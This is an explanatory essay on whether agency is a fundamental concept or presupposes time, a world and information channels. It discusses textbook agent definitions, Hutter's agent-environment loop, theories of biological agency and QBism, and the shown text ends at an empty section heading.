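# Whether agency is a fundamental concept, or presupposes time, a world and information channels

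## What the question asks

An agent is something that acts towards a goal, such as a person choosing a career, a bacterium swimming towards food or a firm setting its prices. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists all rely on the concept, but they disagree about how fundamental it can be in a theory. The usual definitions of an agent already include time, surroundings and a flow of information between the agent and its surroundings, which suggests that agency is less fundamental than these. Yet some physicists and philosophers start with agents and use them to explain other things, and one formal theory starts with choice alone and tries to derive time from it.

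Much of the dispute depends on what "fundamental", "presupposes", "time", "world" and "channel" mean. Each word has more than one meaning, and a claim that is plausible on one meaning may be false on another.

### The textbook definition

The standard definition comes from computer science. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. Actuators are whatever the agent acts with, such as legs, motors or a program's output to a screen. The definition therefore assumes that an agent has an environment, a channel for input from it and a channel for output to it.

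That sentence doesn't mention time, but Russell and Norvig introduce it a few lines later, when they define a percept as the agent's input at a given instant and a percept sequence as everything the agent has perceived so far. The agent's action may depend on the whole sequence to date, but not on anything it has yet to perceive. A table with one action for every possible percept sequence therefore fully describes its behaviour. In their running example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares perceives which square it occupies and whether that square is dirty. That makes four possible percepts, so a table for the first three steps has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 rows. Every row puts percepts before an action, and rows with more than one percept also list them in the order they occurred.

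Other authors include time in the definition itself. Franklin and Graesser's definition, quoted in Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic's *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009), requires an autonomous agent to sense its environment and act on it "over time", so as to affect what it senses "in the future". Recent technical work uses the same elements. The "minimal definition" in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) describes a system that records stimuli from its environment and outputs actions, and the model built on it runs in discrete time steps. The working definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes an "environment interface", which consists of the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

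This agreement may not establish much. Russell and Norvig offer their notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and concede that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would do little to help anyone understand calculators. Their tool requires time, but a different one might not. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that most definitions of this kind rely on undefined words such as "perception", "action" and "goal", so a biologist who is unsure whether a cell is an agent will be just as unsure whether it perceives. They summarize the common core as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. This wording again omits time, although all three think that no agent could exist without it.

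### Three meanings of "fundamental"

A concept can be fundamental simply because a theory leaves it undefined. Every theory has to leave some terms undefined, called primitives, because each definition uses further words, and trying to define all of those either never ends or goes in a circle. Euclid tried to define "point". According to EBSCO's *The Foundations of Geometry*, the mathematician Moritz Pasch gave up the attempt in 1882 and took "point", "line" and "plane" as primitives.

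Geometry also shows how weak this kind of fundamentality is. David Hilbert (1950), in *The Foundations of Geometry*, a reprint of a work based on his lectures of 1898–99, starts with three systems of things that he calls points, straight lines and planes, without defining them. The axioms fix only how they relate. The first axiom is that two distinct points always determine a straight line. Any objects can serve as the points as long as the axioms hold, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hilbert system of axioms* makes explicit. But the first axiom can't be stated without the word "line", so "point" depends on "line" even though it is undefined. In the same way, a theory might leave "agent" undefined and still use "outcome", "environment" or "before" in every axiom about agents.

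A stronger claim is that agency comes first in the order of explanation. The kind of explanation meant here is what philosophers call grounding, which is not causal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fundamentality* (2018), an act is evil because it causes harm. The harm makes the act count as evil, but does not produce the evil in the way a spark produces a fire. Agency would come first if facts about, say, causes or time held because of facts about agents, and nothing further explained the facts about agents. A thing's size does not determine whether it comes first. Some philosophers hold that the parts of the universe exist in virtue of the whole, even though they compose it. So the fact that people consist of cells, and cells of atoms, does not refute the claim.

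Lastly, agency might be among the basic ingredients of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main definitions of "basic". A thing is basic if it depends on nothing else, or if it belongs to a smallest complete collection of things that together determine everything else. The two definitions can give different results when things depend on each other. Suppose no agent could exist without an environment and no environment without an agent. Neither would be independent, but the pair might still belong to a smallest complete collection. Most metaphysicians assume that dependence runs in only one direction and would resist this idea, but the entry treats it as an open, though unorthodox, possibility.

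A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, an economist may leave "agent" undefined for convenience and still believe that neuroscience will one day explain agents completely.

### Two meanings of "presupposes"

The statement that agency presupposes time may mean that nobody can define an agent without mentioning time, or that no agent could exist without time. Either can be true without the other. The definition of "vacuum" needs the concept of matter, because a vacuum is a region with no matter in it, but a vacuum hardly needs matter in order to exist. Conversely, electricity cannot exist without electrons, in a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence*, but physicists had workable definitions of electric current before anyone had discovered the electron.

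A thing can depend on something else for its existence either strictly or loosely. A set depends strictly on its members, because a set with different members would be a different set. An organism depends loosely on its cells, because it must have some but can survive the replacement of any one of them. If agents need an environment, they presumably depend on it loosely, since people remain agents when they move from one environment to another.

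Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent cannot exist without time. They define an agent as an organisation of processes that keep one another going, so nothing frozen at an instant could be one. They add that there must be some delay between a disturbance and the agent's response, or the agent could not regulate anything. The argument is sound for agents that maintain themselves, but someone who uses "agent" for anything that selects among options has so far no reason to accept it.

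Something can be necessarily true of a thing without being part of what it is to be that thing. The philosopher Kit Fine illustrated this with Socrates. Necessarily, if Socrates exists, so does the set whose only member is Socrates, but belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates. Similarly, a proof that every possible agent exists in time would not settle whether time is part of what it is to be an agent.

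### Time, world and channel

"Time" covers at least four things that an agent might need. The simplest is order. Hilbert proved that one can arrange any finite number of points on a line in a sequence in which each lies between its neighbours, and that the only other such sequence is the reverse. Events might have an order like that, with nothing to show which end is the beginning. The second is direction, which determines which of the two sequences runs from earlier to later. The third is duration, the amount of time between events. The written record of a chess game gives the moves in order and in the right direction, but not the time between them. The fourth is a shared order, a single sequence that includes every agent's events.

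Physicists make similar distinctions. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) divides time into order, measure and the present, and treats the thermodynamic arrow, the one-way course of large-scale material processes, as only an "off-spring" of these. *Bridging the neuroscience and physics of time* (2021) warns against treating time as one indivisible notion, because the idea of a present common to the whole universe fails at large scales while other features of time still hold there. The axioms in *Exact Philosophy of Space-Time* (2011) order the states of each basic thing separately and build "local time" from these orderings. They also yield a kind of arrow that has nothing to do with irreversibility. "Direction" may therefore mean either a physical difference between past and future or only a convention about which state counts as earlier.

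The textbook definition requires time to have an order and a direction, because an action may depend on past percepts but never on later ones. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) states the same restriction as a rule that future inputs cannot influence past outputs. Breaking this rule would be like writing down tomorrow's lottery numbers today. The definition counts steps, but a step may last a second or a century. It requires only a local time order, in which one agent's input comes before its output, and does not specify how the events of two agents are ordered relative to each other.

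"World" has two easily confused meanings. In decision theory, a world is one complete way things could turn out. In ordinary speech, the world is what surrounds us. Suppose a pedestrian at a kerb may cross or wait, and a truck may or may not be coming. In the first sense, there are four possible worlds, one for each combination. In the second, the pedestrian's world is the road and the truck. Identifying these surroundings requires a boundary between the pedestrian and the road, but listing the possible worlds does not. Barandiaran and colleagues think the agent itself must draw this boundary. They argue that if an observer draws it instead, the observer is a further agent whose own boundary needs explaining, and so on without end.

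The technical term "environment" has a meaning between these two. It refers to everything in a model that is not the agent and that, together with the agent's choice, determines what happens. Russell and Norvig allow environments that consist entirely of keyboard input and characters on a screen, so an environment need not be physical surroundings in any rich sense.

A channel is a dependence of one variable on another that can carry information. An agent's input channel runs from environment to agent and its output channel from agent to environment, and showing that agency requires one does not show that it requires the other. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) treats the agent itself as a channel from observations to actions, and the environment as a channel from actions to observations. The paper also treats a process with no input as a channel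 whose input alphabet has a single symbol, which never varies and so carries no information. Any process can therefore be described as having an input, so the claim that agents need one has content only if the input can take at least two values.

Opinions differ on whether agents need an information channel to their environment. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic report a classification that includes agents with no perception, completely cut off from their environment. They find that it conflicts with Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent but fits a more general one. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), by contrast, a self-maintaining system stripped of sensing and response remains autonomous but falls short of full agency.

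### One-shot choice, sequential decision and policy

Russell and Norvig discuss a person about to cross a busy road, an example that helps separate three further notions. A pedestrian who must decide once, with eyes shut, whether to cross or wait faces a one-shot choice, which is a single selection among options with no earlier or later choice in the model. If the pedestrian can look before deciding, the decision is sequential. Looking is itself an action, worth taking because of what it will reveal, and the second action can depend on what the pedestrian sees.

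A policy is a rule that settles in advance what to do after every history of inputs and actions the agent might have had. For a pedestrian who has looked and seen either a clear road or a truck, there are four:

| Policy | Road clear | Truck coming |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | cross | cross |
| Cross only if clear | cross | wait |
| Cross only if a truck is coming | wait | cross |
| Always wait | wait | wait |

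The pedestrian could pick one row of this table before leaving home and then carry it out. This turns a sequential decision into a one-shot choice among policies. The policies themselves still involve an order of events, since "cross only if clear" makes sense only if the pedestrian looks before crossing.

### Five positions

The original question divides into four: whether choice needs time at all, whether agency needs time to have a direction, whether several agents need a shared order of events, and whether an agent needs an outside world with inputs and outputs. Five positions are relevant to these questions.

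The computer scientist Marcus Hutter starts with time steps, an environment, and a loop of actions and observations between the environment and the agent, then specifies the agent within that loop. The physicist Christopher Fuchs takes the agent as an undefined starting point for interpreting quantum theory. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price explain causation in terms of agency, holding that one event causes another when bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant starts with choice, which he represents in tables called Cartesian frames, and tries to derive time from it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist David Abel hold that whether a system is an agent depends on how an observer describes it.

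## The view that time, an environment and channels come first

In Marcus Hutter's theory of ideal agents, an agent and an environment take turns exchanging signals. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which systems learn from rewards, uses the same model, and control engineers use it under other names. Like the textbook definition, the model assumes time steps, an environment and two channels, but it does not depend on all three in the same way.

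### The agent-environment loop

Hutter and Shane Legg, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To achieve anything in an environment, an agent must be able to interact with it, so each must be able to send signals to the other. The agent's signals are called actions, and the environment's are called percepts. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

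Write aₜ for the action at step t and eₜ for the percept at step t, which contains an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The environment goes first, so the two together produce a history e₁a₁e₂a₂e₃a₃… Three expressions complete the model:

- π(aₜ | e₁a₁…eₜ) is the agent's policy. It gives the probability of each possible action at step t, given the whole history so far.
- μ(eₜ | e₁a₁…eₜ₋₁aₜ₋₁) is the environment. It gives the probability of each possible percept at step t, given the whole history so far.
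- V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) is the value of the policy in that environment. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all the histories that π and μ could produce together, weighted by their probabilities.

These expressions describe the roles of agent and environment but not how either works. The policy could belong to a computer program, to a person pressing buttons or to a procedure that prints the digits of √e regardless of what it perceives. An earlier paper by Hutter, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives a more mechanical picture, in which agent and environment are two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each has tapes that the other cannot read, and they share two tapes that serve as the channels, one for actions and one for percepts.

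Some details, such as who goes first, are only conventions. The agent goes first in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) and in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), where ν(e | h, a) is the probability that the environment produces percept e after history h and action a. Legg and Hutter say it doesn't matter much who starts. All versions keep the textbook's ban on depending on later signals and apply it to both the environment and the agent. Hutter calls such behaviour "chronological" in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*.

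### Removing the parts

Without the step index t, the history has no order, so "the whole history so far" no longer picks out anything for π or μ to depend on. In the loop, the probability of a history is the product μ(e₁) × π(a₁ | e₁) × μ(e₂ | e₁a₁) and so on, where each factor conditions only on signals that earlier factors have covered. This order prevents an action and a percept from each depending on the other. Without it, they could. If the agent then always copied the percept, and the environment always returned the opposite of the action, no combination of action and percept would be possible. If both copied, several combinations would be possible, and the model would give no probabilities for them.

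The value V depends less on time than the policy does. V is a sum of rewards, and a sum is the same in any order, so V requires only that there be several rewards to add. Order matters, however, if later rewards are discounted. At a discount of 5% per step, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 ten steps ahead and about 0.004 a hundred steps ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid discounting by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Without discounting or such a limit, the number of steps can determine which agent is better. In their example, one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another averages 0.2 for 80 steps as it explores and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 steps they are 900 and 936.

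Deleting the environment removes both μ and V, because there are no longer any probabilities to average over. The policy remains as a rule, but it has no percepts to act on. In this model the agent also loses its goal, which is to maximize reward, because all reward comes from the environment.

The model cannot be written down without time steps and an environment, but it can be written down without channels, although it becomes trivial. If every observation is the same, π is still well defined, but the agent can no longer adapt to what it observes. If the rewards are cut off as well, something outside the agent has to keep track of them. If actions have no effect on percepts, V is still well defined, but every policy has the same value. Legg and Hutter describe a similar case, an environment that responds to actions in intricate ways but always gives the maximum reward, so that every policy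 is optimal, including doing nothing.

### A hidden coin

A small example puts numbers on these differences. A fair coin lies under a cup. The agent may pay 0.1 to look under the cup, and must then guess heads or tails. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong guess pays nothing. Leaving aside policies that choose at random, the agent has six:

| Policy | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected value |
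|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, guess heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Don't look, guess tails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look, guess what the coin shows | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Look, guess the opposite | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Look, guess heads anyway | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Look, guess tails anyway | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The best policy is to look and then guess what the coin shows, which yields 0.9. Looking would remain worthwhile for any penalty below 0.5.

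Suppose the agent has to guess before it looks. Its guess can no longer depend on what the coin shows, so the best remaining policy is to save the fee and guess blindly, for a payoff of 0.5. The result is the same if the model contains no order at all, because then nothing makes what the agent sees available to the guess. It is also the same if the agent looks first but a screen blocks its view. If the coin is removed, no guess is right or wrong, so the payoff is undefined rather than zero.

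Legg and Hutter use a similar game, except that the player sees the coins after guessing. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player has to say how many will land heads. A player who is right keeps both coins. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time and so earns an average of 50 cents a round. Seeing how the coins landed can't help with that round's guess, but it can help in later rounds, for example by showing that the coins are biased.

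As with the pedestrian's policies, the agent under the first set of rules could pick a row of the hidden-coin table in a single choice, but the 0.9 in the third row still depends on the agent looking before it guesses.

### Agents within a physical world

The loop starts with the agent and environment already divided. Researchers who study living things, or toy universes with their own laws, try to explain where this division comes from. They include time for reasons that have little to do with histories of percepts.

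Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. It must be an active source of its interaction with those surroundings, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. And it must regulate that interaction according to its own norms. A gas in a container is not an individual, because only the container holds it together. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and warmth is good for it by its own norms, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors do not serve any norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

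Agency depends on time most clearly through the asymmetry between an agent and its environment. An agent need not supply the energy for its movement, since a gliding bird acts while the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence don't identify agents well either, because a person diving off a cliff moves much like a person falling off it for most of the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues locate the difference in a brief interval before the drop, when the diver's muscles change the conditions under which body and surroundings interact. They write S for the state of the agent and E for the state of the environment. Two equations, dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), give the rate at which each changes and treat agent and environment alike. A third, Δp = H(S), holds only for a limited interval, during which the agent alters p, one of the conditions that govern the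 other two equations. Without time there would be no rates of change and no interval in which the agent could alter p.

It is less clear that the environment comes first on this account. Barandiaran and colleagues define a system's environment as the outside processes that can affect the system and that the system affects in turn. Two organisms in the same drop of water could therefore have different environments, and we would have to identify each organism before we could say what its environment contains. Each organism and its environment come as a pair, even though the water was there before the organisms. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on autonomous systems far from equilibrium, which last only while they exchange matter and energy with their surroundings.

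In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) puts the world first. He asks how anything can act in a universe whose laws settle everything that happens, so he begins with a simple universe. This is a multivariate Markov chain, in which many variables change together in steps and the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current one. A well-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although neither gliders nor agents are part of the rule.

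Following Barandiaran and colleagues, Biehl takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and he looks for such entities in the chain. The standard loop is too restrictive because it ties the agent to a fixed set of variables, whereas a glider occupies different cells as it moves. His entities are patterns that extend over space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. An entity acts at step t if another possible entity could have had exactly the same environment at step t but continued differently at step t + 1, so that the continuation could not have been predicted from the environment. To define perception, he compares entities with identical pasts and groups their possible environments by their effect on what the entity does next.

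Biehl thus derives action and perception from the world's step-by-step development instead of assuming channels. He defines both using consecutive time steps, but his test for whether something is an entity does not require time. He develops that test for Bayesian networks, which are webs of probabilistic dependence that need not involve time or space. On this theory, something can count as an entity without time, but it needs time to act or perceive. The theory is incomplete as an account of agents because soap bubbles also pass the test for entities, and Biehl leaves the pursuit of goals undefined.

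Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson, in *A Matter of Time*, reject treating agency as an unexplained starting point, because this does not show how agents could have emerged gradually from simpler matter. They distinguish four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. It is goal-directed if it tends towards states in which it can survive. It is an agent if its own organization also lets it adjust its interaction with the environment in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can rebuild its own range of possibilities, for example by developing new senses or new standards of success. They think that definitions like Barandiaran's are too broad, since a flame or a thermostat can also return to a stable state. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who would exclude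 the thermostat because its target temperature comes from whoever set it.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's diagrams of living things are an apparent counterexample to López-Díaz and Gershenson's claim about time. The diagrams contain no time, only arrows showing what produces what. If such a diagram captures how an organism produces itself, time might seem optional. López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that an enzyme works on one timescale but wears out and needs replacing on another, so the processes in the diagram could not all happen at once in a physical organism. They therefore assign each arrow a characteristic duration. They concede that this does not prove that every formal kind of self-reference involves time, and that time is far from sufficient for agency, since every chemical reaction takes time. Their argument is convincing about physical organisms, but it does not show that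 every description of an organism must mention time, and Rosen's diagrams suggest that some need not.

### From sequential agents to every agent

The loop and the coin show that an agent needs an order of events, an environment and channels for its later actions to depend on what it observed earlier. Extending this result to every agent requires the further premise that something is an agent only if its actions can depend on what it has already observed.

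Hutter's model doesn't supply this premise. Under it, the procedure that prints the digits of √e is an agent, although nothing it perceives makes any difference to it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, another of Hutter's papers, also treats the agent's lifetime as a minor parameter, and an agent with a lifetime of one step would have no later actions. Ian Foster builds something like the premise into his definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. He requires agents to persist and accumulate state, so an AI model that answers a prompt and retains nothing is not an agent until someone embeds it in a lasting loop of perception and action. But Foster chose this definition to help computer scientists organize their work, and it can do that without covering everything that acts.

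Dovetail, a research group that studies the structure of agents, offers something closer to an argument. Its page *Agent* lists five parts that it considers essential:

- a boundary that separates the agent from its environment
- channels for input and output
- a model of the world
- a representation of the agent's values
- a mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses the values and the model to choose actions

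Time is not on the list, but it is hard to see how anything could plan a sequence of actions without it.

The argument is that anything that reliably pushes the world towards certain outcomes in a wide variety of environments must be able to affect its environment. It must also find out which environment it is in and act accordingly, because a sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another. Dovetail concludes that it must have some kind of model of the environment. The hidden coin is a simple case of this argument. "Heads up" and "tails up" are two environments, and no fixed guess succeeds in both, so an agent that succeeds in both has to look before it guesses.

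This can be developed into a good case for the premise. Agents pursue goals, and that seems to involve more than happening to produce a good result. Someone who correctly calls "heads" may just have been lucky, but if they would also have called "tails" had the coin landed that way, they were evidently trying to be right. If having a goal means being ready to act differently in different circumstances for the sake of the same result, then an agent needs information about its circumstances and some means of affecting them, and the information has to come first. Similarly, Biehl wants to follow an entity over time because he thinks goal-directed behaviour will only show itself in a sequence of actions and perceptions.

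Dovetail's own version applies only when the environments call for different actions, because if one course of action works everywhere, the agent has nothing to find out. Even then, the agent may not need a model of the world. In the coin game, answering "heads" on seeing heads and "tails" on seeing tails is enough. Dovetail is interested in powerful optimizers because it considers them dangerous, but something can be an agent without being powerful or adaptable.

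A more serious problem with the broader case is that having a goal is different from showing evidence of one. A single guess may not let an observer distinguish a chooser from a device that always says "heads", but the two may still differ. Legg and Hutter similarly allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without pursuing any objective or affecting its environment. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is reasonable for measuring intelligence, but it leaves open whether such an agent could exist.

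Suppose the coin in the coin game has a 70% chance of showing heads, and the agent knows this but cannot look. Guessing heads is worth 0.7 and guessing tails 0.3. An agent that guesses heads because heads is more likely has chosen the better option for a reason, though the model gives it no observations and only one action. A defender of the premise can answer that the agent must have learned the odds somehow, so the model has only left out the earlier observations. This is true of people. But an engineer could build the 70% figure into a machine that never observes anything. The defender would then have to say either that the machine chooses nothing or that the engineer's observations count as the machine's own.

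The blind guess therefore casts doubt on the claim that every agent needs an input and a series of steps. The guessing agent still needs an environment, though, because without a coin it would have nothing to guess.

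## The view that agency is an undefined starting point

Hutter's model defines an agent by its place in a loop, so it presupposes the loop. Some researchers instead start with the agent and leave it undefined. The best-developed example is QBism, which interprets quantum theory as a guide that agents use to decide how to act. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash go further, with a formalism in which the world may consist entirely of agents.

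### Quantum states as expectations

In quantum theory, a physicist assigns a quantum state to a system such as an electron and uses it to calculate the probability of each measurement result. The textbook theory therefore mentions observers and measurements in its basic rules, which many physicists find unsatisfactory. John Bell asked what qualifies a physical system as a measurer, and whether any measurement could have happened before the first single-celled creature, or even before the first person with a PhD. A popular response is to treat the quantum state as a real feature of the world and remove the observer from the theory.

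Fuchs (2010), in *QBism, the Perimeter of Quantum Bayesianism*, keeps the observer but denies that the quantum state is real. On his view, a quantum state is an agent's own expectations about what will happen to her if she acts on a system. Two agents may assign different states to the same electron, and there is no correct state. If an agent disappeared, her quantum states would disappear too, but the electron would remain.

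The Born rule, which links quantum states to probabilities, then becomes a rule for keeping one's expectations consistent. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, illustrate it with the spin of an electron-like particle, which comes out either "up" or "down" when measured along any direction. An agent's probabilities for three perpendicular directions, x, y and z, fix her probabilities for all the others. Suppose she thinks "up" has an 80% chance along x, 50% along y and 80% along z. The Born rule requires her to assign "up" a chance of about 92% along the direction midway between x and z. If that seems absurd to her, she should revise at least one of the four numbers, but the rule doesn't determine which. It also excludes some combinations, such as 90% along both x and z.

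This reading gives QBists an answer to the Wigner's friend puzzle. The friend measures a particle inside a closed laboratory and sees a definite result. Wigner, who is outside, assigns the whole laboratory, including the friend, a quantum state that does not single out any result. If quantum states described the world, one of the two would seem to be wrong. Fuchs replies that the state the friend assigns concerns what she may experience next, while Wigner's concerns what he may experience when he opens the door, so they do not conflict. This solution requires agents because it treats quantum states as agents' expectations.

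### Why Fuchs does not derive the agent

Fuchs argues that quantum theory does not have to derive the notion of the agent it was built to help. He compares it with probability theory, which he regards as an extension of logic. Logic tests whether a person's statements are consistent, and probability theory does the same for degrees of belief. Neither explains where the person came from, and no one expects a probability textbook to explain what its reader is made of. He writes that one could not get "flesh and bones out of a calculus for making wise decisions", and he thinks the same is true of quantum theory.

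Near the end of the paper, Fuchs claims more broadly that "Agency, for sure, is not a derivable concept". The comparison with probability theory doesn't establish this. A book of chess openings doesn't explain where chess players come from, but biology and psychology might. Similarly, quantum theory could leave agents unexplained while an account like Barandiaran's explained them completely. To rule this out, Fuchs relies on a nonreductionist philosophy that he takes largely from William James. On this view, physics identifies features that many things share, such as mass, and does not discover a basic stuff that everything else reduces to. Fuchs presents this philosophy as a promising direction suggested by quantum theory and leaves much of the detail to future work. He also says that gambling agents are only where the story of QBism starts.

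*Is QBism a Possible Solution to the Conceptual Problems of Quantum Mechanics?* (2019) challenges the comparison. In classical probability theory, the agent is a passive witness, and the horse wins or loses whether or not anyone has bet on it. In QBism, a measurement has no result without an agent, so the agent is part of what the theory is about and QBists ought to define her. QBists could reply that a measurement result is a consequence for someone, just as winnings require a bettor. But Fuchs thinks that each measurement also brings something new into the world, which is more than anyone claims for a winning bet. If agents help to create facts, it is reasonable to ask which things can do so.

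One research programme tries to model what QBists leave undefined. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) treats measurements as physical interactions between scientists and their experiments, and assumes that agents physically encode their expectations. It then tries to derive a quantum formalism from that model, using ordinary probability theory. Success would suggest that physicists can explain why agents use quantum theory without treating agents as primitive. It would not show that agents follow from quantum theory, since the model starts with scientists.

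### What the undefined agent needs

*Respecting One's Fellow* (DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack, 2020) describes agents without defining them. It says they are entities that can act freely on parts of the world outside themselves, so that the consequences matter to them. A user of quantum mechanics is an agent who can also use the theory to guide decisions. Dogs, artificial life and single-celled euglenas could be agents, though none of them could use the Born rule. A team of scientists who share their notebooks and calculations could even be a single agent.

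The description excludes a computer program that deterministically selects its actions from a look-up table. This differs sharply from Russell and Norvig's view that such a table fully describes an agent's behaviour. But the exclusion depends on the words "freely" and "matter", and DeBrota and colleagues define neither, so Barandiaran's complaint about undefined terms applies here too.

The description also refers to a world outside the agent. Fuchs takes the real world for granted and compares a measurement without an external system to the sound of one hand clapping. DeBrota and colleagues also assume an external world from the outset, and they require a strict separation between an agent and whatever she measures. Both need this world to avoid solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own mind. An agent chooses which measurement to make but has no control over the result, so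 something else must contribute to it.

Pienaar (2020), in *Extending the Agent in QBism*, makes the dependence explicit by taking three notions as fundamental: events, embodied agents and the world. An event is an experience that includes both someone who has it and something experienced. When a person bites into a cookie expecting chocolate chips and is disappointed to taste raisins, the event involves an agent with a tongue and expectations, and a world that contains the cookie. Pienaar warns against thinking of the agent and the world as causes of the event, because they are aspects of it. Frank, Pienaar and colleagues (2026), in *What is Physics For?*, describe the relation between agent and world as fundamental in QBism. They add that the boundary between the two moves as the agent learns to use new instruments, because a measuring device counts as part of her, like a prosthetic hand.

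Like Hilbert's "point", the agent in QBism is therefore undefined but not independent. Agent and world might still both be basic ingredients of reality that depend on each other, an unorthodox possibility described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. In Pienaar's version, events might even be more basic than agents, since he identifies the elements of reality with events and finds agents within them.

QBism also includes something like channels, since the agent acts on a system and the system's response reaches her as an experience. The role of time is less clear. Pienaar says that an action and its result arise together within a single event, so neither comes first in the way that a percept comes before an action in Hutter's loop. The agent also uses the Born rule to test expectations that she holds all at once. But these expectations are about future experiences, and she revises them after each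 result. QBists have shown that one can leave the agent undefined, but they have not tried to do without time.

They also have not said much about the world they take for granted. According to *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics* (2026), QBism may be a coherent reading of quantum theory, but it needs an account of the world that would explain why this reading is appropriate. Fuchs offers the beginning of one. He thinks that every physical system has a "dimension" that does not depend on what anyone believes about the system. This number limits how many results a measurement of the traditional kind can distinguish. He also speculates about what happens between systems when no agent is involved, which leads to problems.

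### Must every physical system be an agent?

Fuchs believes that a new fact comes into being when an agent measures a system. He doesn't want people to be special in this respect. In a 2008 letter headed "Panpsychism", printed in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), he reasons that if he and a tiny system create something new when they meet, any two things probably do. In the 2010 paper, he asks why the same should not be true of "every two parts of the world".

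*Autonomy all the way down* (Fields 2018, first appeared in 2011) argues that QBism makes every quantum system an agent. If any two parts of the world can stand in the relation of observer and system, every physical interaction is a measurement. In QBism, a measurement involves an action, an experience and a change in someone's expectations, so electrons must act, have experiences and hold something like beliefs. Fields reaches a similar conclusion from a theorem by John Conway and Simon Kochen. It implies that if experimenters' choices are not determined by the past, neither are the responses of the particles they measure, so particles have this kind of autonomy if people do.

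Fields illustrates the problem with the Large Hadron Collider. On his reading of QBism, when someone at a computer monitors the collider's beam current, the collider is equally monitoring the person, perhaps their patience or their interest. We have some idea of what it means for a person to pick out the beam current and form beliefs about it, but no idea of what it would mean for the collider to do the same with a person. It is also odd that electrons behave exactly as the Born rule prescribes, while people, for whom QBists say the rule is meant, are notoriously bad at probability.

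A further difficulty concerns the boundary between agent and system. If all systems are agents, so is the rest of the universe, and no observer can avoid interacting with it. Fields concludes that each observer interacts with only one system, everything outside that observer. The outside is real, so this is not solipsism. But the conclusion removes the boundaries between the separate objects that QBists take for granted, such as the particle, the laboratory and the friend.

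The best QBist reply uses the definitions in DeBrota and colleagues. An agent is something to which the consequences of its actions matter, and two electrons could together produce a new fact that matters to neither. Nor do electrons follow the Born rule in the QBist sense. Physicists follow it when they form expectations about electrons, which doesn't make the electrons skilled users of the rule. The theorem about particles doesn't show that they are agents either, because a response can be undetermined without being a choice.

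QBists insist that agents can be physical systems for each other. When Wigner acts on his friend, she may equally regard herself as acting on him, and neither view is privileged. *QBism, Where Next?* (2023) adds that a system is always more than any quantum state assigned to it, so Wigner can assign his friend a state without denying her agency. This does not imply that every physical system is an agent.

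The reply rebuts the claim that QBists must regard electrons as agents. It is a weaker defence of Fuchs's own speculations, since he writes of a world that consists of "an all-pervading 'pure experience'", which is close to what Fields describes. QBists can also deny that anything matters to an electron, but because the terms are undefined, they have no test to show that nothing does.

### Conscious agents

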